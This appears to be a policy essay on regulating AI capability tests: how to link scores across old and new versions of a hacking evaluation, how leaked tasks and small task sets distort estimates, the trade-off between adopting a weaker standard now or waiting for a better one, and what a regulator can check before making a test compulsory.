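Officials may keep an old test because they can compare its scores over time. Exam boards keep scores comparable across different exams by repeating some questions from one exam to the next, a method that test designers call linking or equating. The repeated questions show how much of a change in scores comes from the candidates and how much from the exam.

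Suppose evaluators keep half the tasks in an AI hacking test and replace the other half with harder ones. An older model scored 62.5% on the old version and a newer model scored the same on the new one, so the danger seems not to have changed.

| Tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the test | 75% | 90% (estimate) |
| In both versions | 50% | 75% |
| Added to the test | 25% (estimate) | 50% |

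On the shared tasks, the older model's odds of success were 1 to 1 and the newer model's were 3 to 1, or three times as good. A simple method, based on the Rasch model from educational testing, assumes that this ratio holds for every task. The older model's odds on the removed tasks were 3 to 1, so the newer model's should be 9 to 1, or 90%. Averaging this with its 75% on the shared tasks gives an estimated score of 82.5% on the whole old test. If the old version had a danger mark of 75%, the newer model would be above it, even though the two models have the same raw score.

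The result depends heavily on the shared tasks. If there are only 20, chance alone could easily move the newer model's 75% by ten points in either direction. Leaks are just as serious. If the newer model had seen some of the shared tasks in training and would otherwise have solved only 60% of them, its estimated score on the old test would fall to about 71%, below the danger mark. Evaluators therefore need many shared tasks and need to keep them secret.

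Unlike exam boards, AI evaluators can give an old model the new test at any time, so regulators could require developers to keep older models available. If the older model solves about 25% of the added tasks, the estimate above is probably sound. If it solves 45%, the new tasks may measure a different skill. Linking cannot correct a bad danger threshold, however. If the old threshold was too lenient, the converted one will be too, as critics complained when the EU converted its carbon dioxide targets to the new car test.

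### Waiting also has a cost

Without an official standard, developers keep using tests they choose themselves, some of which are weak. An imperfect official test should therefore be compared with what developers already do.

Suppose developers' own tests prevent 3 units of harm a year. A standard available today would prevent 5, and a better one that will be ready in three years would prevent 10. Adopting the weaker standard now prevents 2 extra units a year for three years, or 6 in total. But if the weaker standard delays the better one, each year of delay allows 5 more units of harm. Early adoption is worthwhile only if it delays the better standard by less than about 14 months. If the early standard prevented only 4 units a year, the limit would be six months.

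Europe took about 12 years to replace its car test after officials knew of the problem. In this example, a delay that long would make waiting much better. But Karnofsky expects early practice to bring better methods sooner, by producing data that research alone can't provide. If he is right, early adoption helps both before and after the better test arrives. A government that is patient in Cabral and Kretschmer's sense would care more about the later years, so it should be especially wary of a test it cannot easily withdraw.

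An early test could also be worse than no test. If developers drop stronger checks after passing the official one, or the public trusts a model more than it should, the standard may prevent fewer than the original 3 units. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for a duty to test and publish the results than for a pass mark that gives legal protection.

### Before making a test compulsory

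A regulator can check most of the likely problems before a test has any legal force:

- Run the test on models that are known to have the dangerous ability and on models that lack it. If the scores do not separate the two groups, the test is not ready.
- Ask a second team to repeat it with different prompts and software. If the results change a lot, the rule has to specify how hard testers must try.
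- Compare the best current score with the highest possible one, and with the best score a year earlier, to estimate how long the test will stay useful.
- Find out who wrote the test, who paid for it and who has seen its tasks.
- Ask which tests developers already use, and whether they are likely to drop better ones.
- Decide who can withdraw the test, on what evidence, and what developers must do until there is a new one.

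The regulator should also plan how to measure whether the rule works. In a paper written for NIST, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, Lane (2024) notes that most standards bodies do not track what their standards achieve. Comparing companies that adopt a voluntary standard with those that don't can mislead, because the adopters may have been more careful from the start. Once a test is compulsory, there may be no untested companies left for comparison. A regulator therefore needs to collect results and incident reports before the rule takes effect, and a trial period is a good time to do it.
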